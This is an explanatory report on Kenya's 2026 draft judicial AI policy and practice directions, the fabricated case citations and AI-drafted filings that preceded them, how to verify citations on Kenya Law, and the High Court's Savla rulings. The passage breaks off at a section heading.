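# Kenya's draft rules on artificial intelligence in court, and the fake citations that preceded them

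## Kenya's courts, legal citations and how AI invents them

In May 2026 the Judiciary of Kenya published two draft documents on artificial intelligence (AI) for public comment. The draft policy would govern the courts' own use of AI. The draft practice directions, which are instructions on how cases are conducted, would also bind people who file papers in court. Ngugi (2026) reported the release of the policy on 15 May in *Judiciary Moves to Regulate AI Use in Courtrooms*, and Muthoni (2026) reported on both drafts on 28 May in *Judiciary moves to regulate AI in courts over AI-generated filings*. The Law Society of Kenya (LSK), the statutory body to which the country's advocates belong, invited its members to comment. According to Radio Generation's *Judiciary cracks down on AI-Generated court filings after fake citations emerge*, the drafts followed incidents in which advocates cited judgments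 that do not exist. Judges had struck out the papers, removing them from the case without deciding its merits.

That explanation needs two qualifications. The policy was already in preparation in August 2025, when Chief Justice Martha Koome presented it mainly as a way to improve case management and legal research (Judiciary of Kenya, *Judiciary to leverage AI to enhance justice*, 2025). Press accounts also tend to merge two problems. Some advocates cited cases invented by generative AI (software that produces text in answer to a prompt), and a man who represented himself used AI to draft his court papers. A court paper can be drafted by AI and contain no inventions. CIPIT's *When the Drafter is Algorithmic*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, makes this point about the pleadings (the formal statements of claim or defence) in one of the rulings.

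### The courts and their rule-makers

Kenya's Constitution divides the courts into superior and subordinate courts (Judiciary of Kenya, *The Judiciary*). The Small Claims Court, a subordinate court, hears disputes worth up to Sh 1 million (Judiciary of Kenya website). The adjudicator who presides must be an advocate with at least three years' experience, according to The Star (2022). Magistrates' courts, which are also subordinate courts (Judiciary of Kenya, *Subordinate courts*), handle much of the everyday civil and criminal work.

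The High Court hears larger and constitutional cases, as well as appeals from lower courts. Kenya Law's *Civil Procedure Act* (1924), which governs civil cases, gives a party who loses in a subordinate court thirty days to appeal, normally to a single High Court judge. A second appeal, to the Court of Appeal, must be based on an error of law or a serious defect of procedure. The Supreme Court, which has seven judges, is the highest court. Its decisions bind every other court under Article 163(7) of the Constitution, which Sheriaplex reproduces.

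The Chief Justice presides over the Supreme Court but does not make procedure alone. A Rules Committee proposes detailed rules for civil cases and advises the Chief Justice on them, and the Chief Justice must consult it before issuing directions under the Civil Procedure Act. Section 81 of the Act gives the committee sixteen members, not counting the Chief Justice, who may join and chair it. The LSK nominates eight of the sixteen, which gives the profession that the draft directions would regulate half of those seats.

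Under the draft policy of the Judiciary of Kenya (2026), the Integrated Case Management Systems (ICMS) Committee would serve as the AI Governance Committee, and no court could deploy an AI system without its approval. Supreme Court judge Isaac Lenaola chairs the ICMS Committee.

### What binds whom

An Act of Parliament binds everyone, subject to the Constitution. The Civil Procedure Rules fill in the detail of the Civil Procedure Act, such as how to serve a summons or bring a counterclaim. The Rules Committee makes them under powers that the Act confers. A judgment on the case-law site judy.legal describes the rules as having the same force of law as the Act, but section 81 of the Act permits only rules that are consistent with it and with other written law.

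A practice direction ranks lower. Section 81(3) allows the Chief Justice, in consultation with the Rules Committee, to issue directions "to resolve procedural difficulties arising under this Act". The phrase is fairly narrow, and an advocate could dispute whether it covers a duty to disclose how a document was written. The section also applies only to civil cases, but Chief Justices have other powers to draw on. Kenya Law's *Practice Directions Relating to Case Management in the Commercial and Admiralty Division* (2014) cite two articles of the Constitution and section 10 of the Judicature Act, while the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Practice Directions* are based on that court's own rules. A single set of AI directions for every court would probably need several of these legal bases.

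Practice directions still have practical force. Kenya Law's *The High Court (Organization and Administration) (General) Rules* allow a registrar to refuse a document that does not comply with practice directions, and the court may respond to a breach according to its seriousness. The Civil Procedure Act also requires every party and advocate to comply with the court's directions, and section 3A preserves the court's inherent power to prevent abuse of its process. A judge can therefore act against a fabricated authority (a cited judgment or statute that does not exist) without a special AI rule.

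An internal policy binds the institution that adopts it, its staff and, through their contracts, its suppliers. The Judiciary of Kenya addresses its draft policy to judges, magistrates, court staff and technology vendors, so an advocate in private practice could ignore it without breaking any rule. For that reason, the policy calls for separate practice directions on AI in proceedings and requires the Judiciary to involve the LSK in writing them. In a statement quoted by Nairobi Law Monthly, the LSK said the draft directions support the "practical implementation" of the policy. They would also extend legal duties to people whom the policy cannot bind.

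### Why a false citation does damage

Kenya is a common-law country, so its judges decide new cases partly by following earlier ones. A court must follow a higher court's ruling on the same point of law, and it gives weight to rulings from courts of equal rank. Advocates therefore fill their submissions with authorities, meaning statutes and earlier judgments that support an argument. A judge who accepts an authority often repeats it in the judgment, where other advocates find it and may cite it in turn. Kenya Law counts 747 citations of one 1989 Court of Appeal judgment on jurisdiction, *Owners of the Motor Vessel "Lillian S" v Caltex Oil (Kenya) Ltd*.

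The system works only if the earlier cases exist. When one does not, the opposing advocate has to search widely before concluding that it does not exist, and the client pays for those hours. A litigant in person, who has no advocate, may not know how to search at all.

The judge either repeats the same search or risks deciding the case on law that does not exist. In a May 2025 speech, reported in TechCabal's *Kenya's Supreme Court warns against AI use after lawyers submit fake citations* (2025), Lenaola asked judges and lawyers to imagine a judge who delivers a judgment and then learns that "all the authorities are fake". At a later technology summit, covered in CIO Africa's *Judiciary Set To Launch AI Adoption Policy Framework*, Lenaola worried most about the Supreme Court itself citing something AI had invented. An appeal can correct a High Court judge who has relied on a false case, but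 no court sits above the Supreme Court, and every other court would have to follow its decision.

CIO Africa counts seven incidents in Kenyan courts and reports that none of the invented case law appeared in a judgment. The count can include only inventions that someone noticed.

### How a language model produces a case that does not exist

ChatGPT and similar tools run on language models. Developers train these models on a very large body of text to estimate which token, or fragment of a word, is likely to follow a given stretch of text.

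Suppose an advocate asks such a tool, with no database attached, for a High Court decision that a landlord must give notice before locking out a tenant. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It is likely to start with a Kenyan surname, followed by "v" and the name of a company. Then it adds a recent year in brackets, the code for the High Court because the request mentioned that court, a number of four or five digits, and the abbreviation that ends Kenyan citations. If the advocate wants a quotation, the same process produces a numbered paragraph in the style of a Kenyan judge, with a conclusion that fits the request. Each piece is likely given the text before it, but the software never checks a list of cases, so it can cite a case that does not exist.

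Models often cite famous decisions correctly because the training text repeats them many times. They learn a decision that appears only once or twice much less well, and may join its name to another case's date or subject. Serial numbers are especially hard to reproduce. Laws.Africa's *Medium-Neutral Citations (MNC)* explains that the software behind Kenya Law takes the highest number so far for that court and year and adds one, so the number carries no information about the parties or the dispute. The numbers also do not always follow date order. In Kenya Law's *High Court* list for 2025, a judgment of 31 December has number 19140 and one of 23 December has number 19318. A model may have memorised a number or be able to look it up, but it cannot work it out from the details of the case. Asking the tool whether the case is real gives little protection if it does not run a search, because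 the answer comes from the same process that produced the citation.

With retrieval, the software first turns the question into a search of a legal database, then gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. The names and numbers in that answer can come from actual records, which the user can open. According to CIO Africa, the Judiciary plans its own tool, Hakimu.ai, linked to the portal that holds its cases.

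Less visible errors remain. The search may return a case on a related point. Every judgment summarises the arguments of both sides, and the model may present the losing party's argument as the court's decision. An advocate can then cite a real case, which opens correctly on Kenya Law, for a proposition that the judgment does not support. A higher court may also have since overturned the ruling, or the model may add a case from its training to those the search supplied.

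Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured errors of this sort in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by putting more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, all of which used retrieval. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, the usual term for false output that reads as fact. They also counted answers that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested without retrieval, did worse. The tests date from 2024 and concern American law, and developers have replaced the underlying models several times since. The figures are therefore better evidence that retrieval does not eliminate errors than of how often a Kenyan advocate would meet one in late 2026.

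Kenyan judges are wary of AI. CIO Africa reports that in a February 2026 survey of Lenaola's colleagues, 43.6% of respondents used AI and 72.6% said they were afraid to use it because of hallucinations.

### Checking a citation on Kenya Law

Kenya Law, the official public database of Kenyan judgments and statutes, holds more than 275,000 judicial decisions. Each recent decision has a unique reference called a neutral citation. In [2025] KEHC 19318 (KLR), for example, 2025 is the year the judgment was delivered, KEHC is the code for the High Court of Kenya, 19318 is the serial number, and KLR shows that Kenya Law assigned the reference. The full citation adds the parties, the court's own case number and the date, which here are *Savla v Commission on Administrative Justice*, Application E120 of 2025, and 23 December 2025.

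An advocate might offer "*Otieno v Baraka Traders Limited* [2025] KEHC 19318 (KLR)", a citation made up for this example, as authority on tenants' rights. It looks normal. The table compares a check of the genuine citation with a check of an invented one.

| Step | Genuine citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference | The parts are in order, and 19318 falls within the High Court's range for 2025 | The form is often perfect, but a number such as 48210 is far too high for a year with about 19,000 listed judgments |
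| Find the number in the High Court's 2025 list | It belongs to *Savla* | It belongs to *Savla*, not to *Otieno*; another invented number might belong to nothing |
| Search for the parties' names | The same record appears | Nothing appears, or a similar name with a different number and date |
| Open the judgment and compare its heading | Court, case number, parties and date agree | There is no such judgment to open, or the details conflict |
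| Search for the quoted words and read around them | The words appear, and the judge is stating the court's own view | The words are missing from the judgment |

The searches need no special skill. Kenya Law's *Search content* tells users to type a document's name into the search bar, put quotation marks around an exact phrase, and try different or fewer terms if nothing turns up. In the High Court of Kenya's *Saini v Nation Media Group Plc* (2025), for example, the heading gives the neutral citation first, then the court and its station, the division, the case number, the judge, the date and the parties. A person or AI inventing a case has to get all of these details right at once.

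Failing to find a case in a search does not prove that the citation is fabricated. According to Laws.Africa, a decision receives its number only after staff have captured and reviewed it, so a judgment from last week may not have one yet. Editors can also correct the parties' names later, so a small difference in spelling is weak evidence of fabrication. An advocate who relies on an unlisted decision can settle the question by producing a copy.

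Reading the passage takes longest, and an advocate in a hurry is likely to skip it once the number and names match. But no other check in the table will catch a real case cited for a point it does not support.

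## The first fabricated authorities and the first warnings, May 2025 to February 2026

On 28 April 2025 Justice Alexander Muteti overturned George Onyango's conviction for robbery with violence because the prosecution had produced no certificate authenticating the CCTV footage that identified him. Muthoni (2026), in *Judges raise concern over lawyers use of AI in cases*, reports Muteti's reasoning that without such certificates, deepfakes and tampering could lead courts to convict innocent people. Muthoni mentions no finding that anyone had altered this footage. Less than three weeks later, a more senior judge raised the problem of AI's effect on legal argument.

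### Lenaola's warning

On Friday 16 May 2025, Supreme Court judge Isaac Lenaola told the Judiciary Digital Transformation Conference about a case he had been reading the day before. Lawyers had used AI to write their submissions to the judge. "The language was beautiful," Lenaola said, but when the judge looked up the authorities, every one was fake (Capital FM, *Justice Lenaola warns lawyers against using AI in court submissions*).

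In the remarks that Capital FM and TechCabal quote, Lenaola gives no parties, court, date or country, so it is unclear which case he meant or whether it was Kenyan. It may have been foreign, although both outlets ran the story as a warning to Kenyan lawyers, which could easily lead readers to assume that Kenyan lawyers had filed the submissions. Lenaola also drew on foreign examples in the speech, and courts in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had by then met the same problem. He cannot have meant the one Kenyan judgment on fabricated authorities that the press has reported in any detail, because it came ten weeks after the speech.

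According to Capital FM, Lenaola said that misuse of AI had led to disciplinary action against judges in Colombia, New York and Brazil, but the New York cases in TechCabal's report involve lawyers. In 2023 a federal judge there fined lawyers $5,000 after they admitted using ChatGPT to write a brief with non-existent opinions and invented quotations. In 2024 another New York lawyer was in trouble over a non-existent case.

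Lenaola then made a request to judges as well as lawyers: "until we give you guidelines, please avoid AI for now". Capital FM took him to mean AI in court filings, but read literally, his words also cover a judge who asks a chatbot to summarise a long affidavit and an advocate who uses one to tidy up a letter.

The request had no legal force because Lenaola did not have the Chief Justice's power to issue practice directions, so an advocate who ignored it but checked every citation broke no rule.

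Lenaola also said that he had just put together a team to write guidelines for the use of AI "by our courts", and that the LSK was involved. Such guidelines would not obviously apply to the lawyers in his story, who worked for clients. The Judiciary later drafted separate practice directions to cover such lawyers.

### Wambugu and Mwangi

On 28 July 2025 Justice Kizito Magare of the High Court decided a dispute between Michael Wambugu and James Mwangi. Mwangi said that Wambugu owed him Sh 97,200 (about US$750). According to Muthoni, Wambugu's lawyer cited decisions that did not exist. Magare threw out Wambugu's case and ordered Sh 45,000 in costs.

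Muthoni does not explain how such a small debt reached the High Court. The case most likely came on appeal. The sum is small enough for the Small Claims Court, and the party whose case failed was Wambugu, the alleged debtor, which would make sense if he was challenging a lower court's order to pay.

"It is not edifying for counsel to cite fictitious decisions to the court," Magare said, adding that such decisions mostly come from AI. He said this was the reason for the new reference system, which "pins a case to a particular neutral citation".

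The comment probably explains how he caught the problem, though Muthoni does not describe the search. The judge could look up any neutral citations the lawyer supplied, and their absence would have been a reason to check. Before neutral citations, a judge who did not recognise a case name had to consider that the decision might be in an old volume of law reports or an unpublished court file. Muthoni gives no neutral citation for Magare's own judgment, so readers cannot look it up in the way he recommends.

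The evidence that AI was responsible is weaker than the evidence that the cases were fake. Magare's "mostly" seems to describe where fictitious decisions now come from, and is not obviously a finding about what this lawyer did. The New York lawyers of 2023 admitted using ChatGPT, but Muthoni reports no such admission here. The lawyer could also have copied the citations from someone else's submissions or made them up. AI is still the most plausible explanation, because a language model without a database readily produces convincing case names. Where the citations came from made little difference to the court, because the cases were false either way.

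It is also unclear how much the false citations hurt Wambugu. The Standard's *Court's rejection of AI filings divides lawyers* reports that Magare dismissed the case "after finding" that the citations were fictitious, which does not establish that they were the reason. The appeal might have failed anyway if it had no real authority behind it. The order to pay Sh 45,000 in costs may not have been a penalty for the citations either, because the loser of a Kenyan civil case normally pays the winner's costs. The sum was 46% of the disputed debt, which is a lot for the loser of a small claim.

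Muthoni describes an order against Wambugu's case but mentions no fine or disciplinary referral for the lawyer. If that account is complete, the client was penalised for a mistake in work he had hired a professional to do and probably could not check himself. The New York judge had fined the lawyers. A rule meant to change how advocates behave would do better to follow that example, since advocates decide whether to check their citations.

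The Standard adds that Magare warned against relying on AI for research and drafting. In the words Muthoni quotes, Magare criticises only the citing of fictitious decisions, which leaves room for an advocate to draft with AI and then verify the result. In two 2026 rulings, the High Court went further and objected to the use of AI for drafting.

### How many incidents there have been

CIO Africa's count of seven incidents in which lawyers cited imaginary cases appears in an article about a speech by Lenaola. The figure may well have come from him, but the article does not attribute it to anyone, name any cases or give any dates.

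Only one incident on the public record clearly fits the description, and that is Wambugu and Mwangi. Two others might.

| | Wambugu and Mwangi | The case Lenaola described | The Kabete land appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | High Court, 28 July 2025 | Unknown; before 16 May 2025 | Unknown |
| Who cited the authorities | Wambugu's advocate | Lawyers | The appellant's lawyer |
| What was wrong | Decisions that did not exist | Every authority was fake | A case on an unrelated subject; possibly real |
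| How it came to light | The judge noticed; method not reported | The judge cross-checked the authorities | Not reported |
| Consequence | Case dismissed, Sh 45,000 in costs | Unknown | A warning from the judge about AI |
| Does it belong in a Kenyan count? | Yes | Only if the case was Kenyan | Only if the citation was invented |

The Daily Nation's *Judge warns lawyers over AI after bizarre LGBTQ case citation* describes an appeal against a judgment about land in Kabete, on the edge of Nairobi, in which a lawyer cited a case about forced anal examinations. Kenya's Court of Appeal did rule in 2018 against the use of these examinations on men suspected of homosexuality, so the lawyer may have cited a real decision that had nothing to do with land. An AI tool could also have invented a land case and given it the citation of a different judgment, which the judge would have found on looking up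 the reference. Only the invented land case would count as a fabricated authority. In either situation, reading the first page of the cited judgment would have been enough to catch the mistake.

On present evidence, the best-known Kenyan dispute about AI in court papers should not be counted as a case of fabricated authorities. Nayan Savla, who represented himself, used AI to help prepare his papers but told the court that he had checked them and that they contained no fabricated authorities, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: High Court Cautions Against Misuse of AI in Legal Documents*.

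That leaves at least four of the seven incidents, and perhaps six, unidentified. They may be genuine. A judge can spot a false citation during a hearing, rebuke the advocate and never mention it in writing, or an advocate can withdraw the submissions before the judge rules. The Judiciary could know about such incidents from its own judges even though outsiders could not find them on Kenya Law. But without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether the seven include Savla's papers, real cases cited for the wrong point, or the same incident counted twice.

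Press reports from May 2026 claim more than this evidence supports. Radio Generation attributes the Judiciary's draft rules to "a rise in cases" in which advocates filed fake authorities and substandard AI-generated material. Cases may have risen, since more lawyers were using the tools, but neither a total of seven with no dates nor a single well-reported judgment can show that they did. Radio Generation also says judges struck out pleadings over advocates' false citations. However, the press describes a dismissal in the Wambugu case, and the striking-out order Muthoni describes was made against Savla, who had no advocate.

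The count is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Kenya Law lists 19,159 High Court judgments for 2025. If all seven incidents had happened in that court in that year, they would amount to about one for every 2,700 listed judgments, but that figure depends on how often somebody checks the citations. In a commercial dispute worth hundreds of millions of shillings, each side pays advocates to check the other's authorities, but in a dispute over Sh 97,200 nobody can afford many hours of that, so the judge has to do it.

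The claim that no invented case has influenced a judgment also depends on checking. As far as anyone can tell, it is true of Wambugu and Mwangi, because Magare noticed the invented cases. Testing it more widely would mean taking a sample of judgments, looking up every authority the judge relied on, and counting those that do not exist. Neutral citations would make much of this easy to automate.

### Policy work, August 2025 to February 2026

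On 11 August 2025, two weeks after Magare's judgment, Chief Justice Martha Koome told a delegation from Ethiopia's Federal Supreme Court that the Judiciary was developing an Artificial Intelligence Adoption Policy Framework. The delegation had come to Nairobi to learn about electronic case management. According to the Judiciary's published statement, Koome said the framework would guide the introduction of AI tools while protecting judicial independence, data privacy and due process. She also expected AI to help with predictive analytics and administration.

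The statement does not mention fabricated authorities or advocates' use of AI, which is a little surprising given the timing and Lenaola's speech at the same event. The simplest explanation is that the framework was a plan for modernising the courts, and that rules for lawyers were a separate project that was less advanced. Koome did talk about court users who could not manage the technology. She said the Judiciary was setting up help desks in court stations and at Huduma Centres, the government's walk-in service offices, to help the poor, the elderly and others file documents online. These people may also be tempted to use a free chatbot to write their court papers, and a help desk would be a sensible place to warn them about false citations.

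The Judiciary was more direct about the problem in a commitment it made through the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish reform plans and work on them with civil society groups. The Open Government Partnership's *Create a Digital Justice Framework* states that unregulated use of AI research tools "has resulted in 'hallucinated' precedents". It attributes these to off-the-shelf products and says the false cases waste resources on fact-checking and undermine legal certainty. It does not identify any of the cases or say whether the tools were used by advocates, litigants or the courts' own staff.

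The same document describes courts that are badly placed to catch such errors. They lack dedicated stenographers and researchers, and judges have to listen, interpret and write the record at the same time. Judges who take down evidence by hand have little time to check the authorities that lawyers cite.

The Judiciary promised two remedies. It would write guidelines on the use of AI, and it would set up a Fact-Check Unit to audit AI output, correct false precedents and publish a report on accuracy every quarter. The plan had three phases:

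- In the second half of 2025, the Judiciary would draft the guidelines and a data governance policy and circulate both for comment. It would also test electronic filing, AI transcription, interpretation and software for detecting conflicts of interest in the Nairobi High Court and two county courts.
- In the first half of 2026, it would train judges, researchers, registry staff and interpreters, extend the systems to five more centres, and launch the Fact-Check Unit with its first quarterly report.
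- Between July 2026 and June 2027, it would extend the systems to all 47 counties, bring the AI and data policies into force, and add compliance checks to its annual audits.

The Fact-Check Unit is the most interesting of these promises, because it could produce the figures missing from the count of seven. If it audits only the output of the Judiciary's own research tools, it will miss submissions like those of Wambugu's lawyer. If it also samples what advocates file, it could estimate how often false authorities reach a judge and how often they go unnoticed. The Open Government Partnership text refers to "AI-generated research" but doesn't specify whose. A quarterly report would also come too late for many affected parties. If the unit found a false authority two months after a subordinate court's judgment, the usual thirty days for an appeal would have passed, and the discovery might help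 only someone who could persuade a court to extend the time.

The choice of suppliers is also in some tension with the plan's explanation that the false precedents came from off-the-shelf tools. The plan names OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Canadian company Cohere as partners for language models to be used in interpretation and research. This is defensible if the Judiciary connects the models to its own records and requires them to link each answer to a judgment. Some errors would still remain, which is a good reason to have the Fact-Check Unit running before judges begin to depend on the tools. Under the timetable, the unit starts after the first pilots, although the research tools are not on the list of pilots.

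Other parts of the plan are less convincing. One milestone is to publish a survey showing at least 85% user satisfaction, which sets the result before the survey is done. The role planned for civil society groups could matter more. The LSK and legal aid organisations would sit on local court user committees and help design the digital tools, and groups that work with poor litigants would monitor the rollout for bias and exclusion.

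CIO Africa reports that the Judiciary's policy also drew on a tour of Brazil, Israel and India. Brazil, with a backlog of 80 million cases, has a binding resolution on AI in the courts, a committee to oversee it, a system for classifying risks and a shared AI platform called Sinapses. Israel relies on a national ethics policy and has no separate framework for its judiciary. In India, where more than 50 million cases are pending, the Supreme Court has published a white paper and the High Court of Kerala has gone further than most, but other courts have done little. Kenya's draft policy looks closest to Brazil's approach, at least in giving a central committee control over which systems the courts may use.

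The Judiciary was due to circulate the guidelines by the end of 2025, but the drafts did not appear until May 2026, a year after Lenaola had asked judges and lawyers to wait for them. By the February 2026 survey, many of his colleagues were already using AI.

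## Two rulings against AI-drafted court papers, March and April 2026

The Judiciary was still preparing its guidelines when two High Court judges at Milimani, Nairobi's main court complex, ruled on papers they believed AI had written. Both rulings concern Nayan Mansukhlal Savla, who represented himself and whose name some newspapers spell Salva. In the published parts of the rulings, neither judge found that he had cited a fabricated authority. The judges had to decide whether a person may use AI to write court papers at all.

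### Savla's two cases

Savla's dispute with the Kenya Psychiatric Association began in June 2022, when he asked it for its policies, code of conduct and information on how to complain about a member. The Commission on Administrative Justice, known as the Ombudsman, backed his request. It gave the association's chief executive seven days to let him see the records and said the association should publish such information anyway. According to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rejects AI-drafted filing, says applications must be human-written* (2026), Savla could not get the association to comply, so he petitioned the High Court.

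The association objected that the court had no jurisdiction. In February 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye decided to hear that objection first and set a timetable for written submissions from 5 March to 19 May. Savla filed an urgent application to suspend the timetable, saying it would make him spend time and money on a step that might be unnecessary. He told the court that he had limited resources and vulnerabilities from past involuntary psychiatric treatment, as Nation's *Judge throws out case after man drafts court papers using AI* also reports.

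By then Savla was suing the Commission as well. The Commission counted more than 44 complaints from him. It told the court that it had decided or given advice on all of them, and also that it was still processing some. Savla opened the case with a motion dated 24 September 2025, which he amended on 3 December. The Commission filed no response, and on 23 December Justice John Chigiti gave judgment for Savla. According to CIPIT, Chigiti declared that the Commission had breached Savla's rights to equality, dignity, information and fair administrative action. He gave it two months to produce a schedule showing the status of every complaint, and awarded Savla his costs.

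In January 2026 Savla applied for a review of the judgment he had won. Chigiti was due to rule on the application on 16 April.

### Mwamuye's ruling in the psychiatric case

Mwamuye struck out the application to suspend the timetable, along with its supporting affidavit (a sworn written statement of facts). According to Capital FM's *Milimani court strikes out AI-generated application, orders fresh filing*, published on Wednesday 11 March, he ruled on a Friday, presumably 6 March.

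Several of Mwamuye's reasons were procedural and concerned mistakes that a litigant could make without using AI. Savla's motion did not comply with Order 51 rule 13 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which requires a set notice at the foot of every motion warning the other side that the court may make orders in its absence. His affidavit did not conform to Order 19 rules 4 and 5, which deal with formal matters such as the signatory's details and the numbering of paragraphs. According to The EastAfrican, Mwamuye also objected that Savla had not used Form D, the template for formal applications in constitutional petitions. He was also concerned that a commissioner for oaths, the official before whom a person swears an affidavit, had accepted one with an electronic signature.

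After a "general review" of Savla's two documents, Mwamuye was then satisfied that both were machine-generated. He held that, as the law stands, AI output "cannot be a proper substitute for human-drawn documents", and that parties must draft "by their own hand" or through their legal representatives.

The press reports mention no admission, expert evidence or technical test behind this finding. It is hard to tell from style alone whether a chatbot wrote a legal document, because advocates and chatbots use many of the same stock phrases. Mwamuye may well have been right about these two documents, but another judge could not easily repeat a "general review" and be confident of the result.

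It is also unclear how far the finding affected the outcome. Only the reasons that a decision depends on bind lower courts, and a judge's other remarks are merely persuasive. Since the procedural defects were enough to strike out the application, an advocate could argue that the statement about AI was merely persuasive. But Mwamuye also said that amendment could not cure the defects. A litigant can easily add a missing notice to a motion but cannot change the fact that a machine wrote it, so Mwamuye may have counted AI authorship among the defects.

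Another sentence in the ruling is hard to interpret. As The EastAfrican quotes it, Mwamuye called the defects "mere procedural technicalities" but also held that they prevented the affidavit from being an affidavit at all. The sentence would make more sense with a "not" before "mere". Capital FM read it as written and reported that the court accepted that the defects were largely technical.

If the formal defects were technical, Mwamuye could have overlooked them. Article 159(2)(d) of the Constitution tells courts to do justice without undue regard to technicalities. A party's submissions in the High Court of Kenya's *In re GW (Subject)* (2025) traced this principle through decisions of the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. In the same court's *In re MOO* (2023), a judge relied on Article 159 to excuse a family who had started their case with the wrong kind of document. The judge also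 excused their affidavit, which named one person as having sworn it but was signed by two. The comparison is imperfect, because the family's children had all consented to the application, whereas Savla had an opponent, but it suggests that the formal defects alone need not have been fatal.

Savla's petition against the association still stood. Mwamuye ordered no costs and, according to Capital FM, allowed Savla to file a new application and affidavit that complied with the rules. This permission was of limited use because Savla had wanted to stop a timetable that was already under way, and it continued while he rewrote his papers.

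Several press accounts misdescribe this ruling. Mwamuye struck out only one application and its affidavit, but Nation's headline said he threw out a "case", and The Standard later reported that he struck out a "suit". Ngugi, crediting The EastAfrican, wrote that the application cited non-existent cases, but The EastAfrican's report does not contain that claim. Muthoni wrote that Mwamuye thought Savla's claims could not be authenticated because they came from AI. In the published extracts, Mwamuye questions the documents' form and authorship but does not address whether Savla's claims were true. Nation and The EastAfrican suggest that AI introduced the procedural flaws. This is plausible, since a chatbot may not follow Kenya's forms, but in the extracts Mwamuye lists the flaws and the use of AI as separate problems.

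### Chigiti's ruling of 16 April

On 17 March the Commission asked Chigiti to set aside the December judgment and alleged that Savla had generated his pleadings with AI. Capital FM names the Commission as a party in the psychiatric case too, so the Commission probably got the idea for this allegation from Mwamuye's ruling eleven days earlier.

The High Court of Kenya's ruling begins with the parties' arguments, most of which concern email. The Commission argued in paragraphs 2 to 11 that it had never received the amended motion, and that several filings in quick succession had left it unsure which one to answer. Savla replied that the Commission had acknowledged his first email on 9 October 2025, and that he had sent the amended motion at 3.30 p.m. on 4 December. He said a constitutional commission with its own lawyers could not plead confusion after months of silence. He also pointed out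 that the draft response it now offered was unsigned and undated.

Savla answered the AI allegation in paragraphs 45 to 47 and 59 to 63. He said the Commission had produced no metadata, no forensic report and no example of a fabricated authority, false quotation or inaccurate citation. He said he had used "ordinary digital tools (including legal research tools)", but had reviewed, edited and adopted every document and took responsibility for its contents. He added that, as a litigant in person, he was using lawful tools to take part effectively in his case.

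Chigiti treated this as an admission (paragraphs 68 and 86), but it was a limited one. According to the ruling's summary of his case, Savla neither admitted nor clearly denied using generative AI, and Chigiti himself wrote of "unknown tools or artificial intelligence". Savla's reliance on the lack of proof makes it likely that he used a chatbot, but the judge did not determine which tool he used or for what.

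Chigiti first considered whether it is legal to draft pleadings with AI. He began with Order 2 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which requires parties to divide a pleading into numbered paragraphs, write dates and sums in figures, and state the material facts briefly without the evidence. He did not identify any of these requirements that Savla's pleadings failed to meet.

In paragraphs 78 to 80, Chigiti argued that uniform pleadings help judges hear cases and write judgments, and assure litigants of equal treatment. He said that representing himself did not entitle Savla to drafting tools and methods "exclusively available to him". He called the use of such tools "deplorable" and warned of a "litigation disaster" if courts allowed departures from the drafting rules.

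Chigiti held in paragraphs 81 and 83 that a litigant in an adversarial system who drafts with AI gains an unfair advantage over the opponent, and that this is an affront to the right of access to justice in Article 48 of the Constitution. He added in paragraph 85 that the Rules Committee had not yet provided for drafting with electronic tools or AI.

Chigiti said Savla should have told the court at the outset how he had drafted the pleadings. The court did not know which tools Savla had used, how they worked or what instructions he had given them, and only Savla could tell which passages the tools had produced. Savla could not vouch for the accuracy of those passages himself, because that would make him a judge in his own case (paragraph 86). But Chigiti also wrote that if Savla had told the court, "then the court would have struck out his case" (paragraph 89).

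Chigiti concluded in paragraph 91 that "a judgment that flows from this illegal process cannot stand", and set the judgment aside. In the next paragraph he added that it did not matter how well a party argued a case if the pleadings were illegally drafted. Paragraph 98 bars "the applicant" from filing machine-generated pleadings "in any court" until Kenyan law provides for them.

The bar is badly worded. Two sentences earlier in the same paragraph, "the applicant" means the Commission, which had brought the application, so read literally, the bar applies to the Commission. Chigiti must have meant Savla. The bar is also missing from the formal orders at the end of the ruling, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce it. If it has effect, it is very wide. "Any court" includes the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, whose filings a High Court judge does not ordinarily control. "Machine-generated"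 is not defined, so it could cover a sentence completed by a word processor as well as a chatbot's draft.

Chigiti made only two formal orders. He set aside the December judgment and the orders that depended on it, and he struck out Savla's review application of 20 January, with costs against Savla. He did not dismiss the suit or strike out its underlying motion, although he had just called the drafting illegal. Nor did he expressly grant the Commission's request for permission to file a response. Savla still has a live case, founded on papers that the judge considers improper. He is also better off than if he had been candid, because on Chigiti's account he would have lost the whole case if he had made the disclosure.

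### How the press reported the April ruling

Capital FM (2026) and allAfrica carried a report that gets the ruling backwards. In allAfrica's version, the court "dismissed allegations" that Savla had improperly generated his documents with AI, because such claims need verifiable evidence. Walter (2026), in *Court cautions litigants against using AI in drafting legal documents*, similarly reported that the court found no evidence for the allegation, and did not mention that Savla had lost his judgment. It was Savla who argued that forensic proof was needed. Kenyan judges often summarise each side's case at length before giving their own view, and the reporters seem to have mistaken the summary in paragraphs 45 to 61 for findings.

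Radio Generation correctly reported that Chigiti set the judgment aside, but it also said he dismissed the Commission's explanation for failing to respond. Chigiti granted the Commission's application without deciding whether it had received the amended motion or whether its confusion was a good excuse. The criticism of "personalized drafting tools" that Radio Generation quotes in this connection was aimed at Savla.

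The Standard reported the result correctly but misleadingly explained that the issue was not AI itself but the fact that Savla had misled the court. Under paragraph 89, an honest user of AI would also have lost. The Standard and Nairobi Law Monthly's *High Court Ruling Sparks Debate on AI Use in Kenyan Legal Filings* also misquote the ruling as saying "a judgment flowing from such a process cannot stand". The original wording is "this illegal process", and the court used the omitted word "illegal" to condemn AI drafting itself.

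HapaKenya's *High Court Declares That Legal Pleadings Drafted by AI Are Illegal* (2026) states both orders accurately, and its headline is a fair reading of paragraphs 91 and 92. But the article goes too far in reporting that AI has no standing in Kenyan courtrooms. Chigiti ruled on pleadings, and did not address AI in legal research that an advocate then checks, or in the courts' own transcription and administration. CIPIT's commentary makes a smaller error in saying that the Commission appealed, when it went back to the same judge.

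### Whether AI drafting is improper in itself

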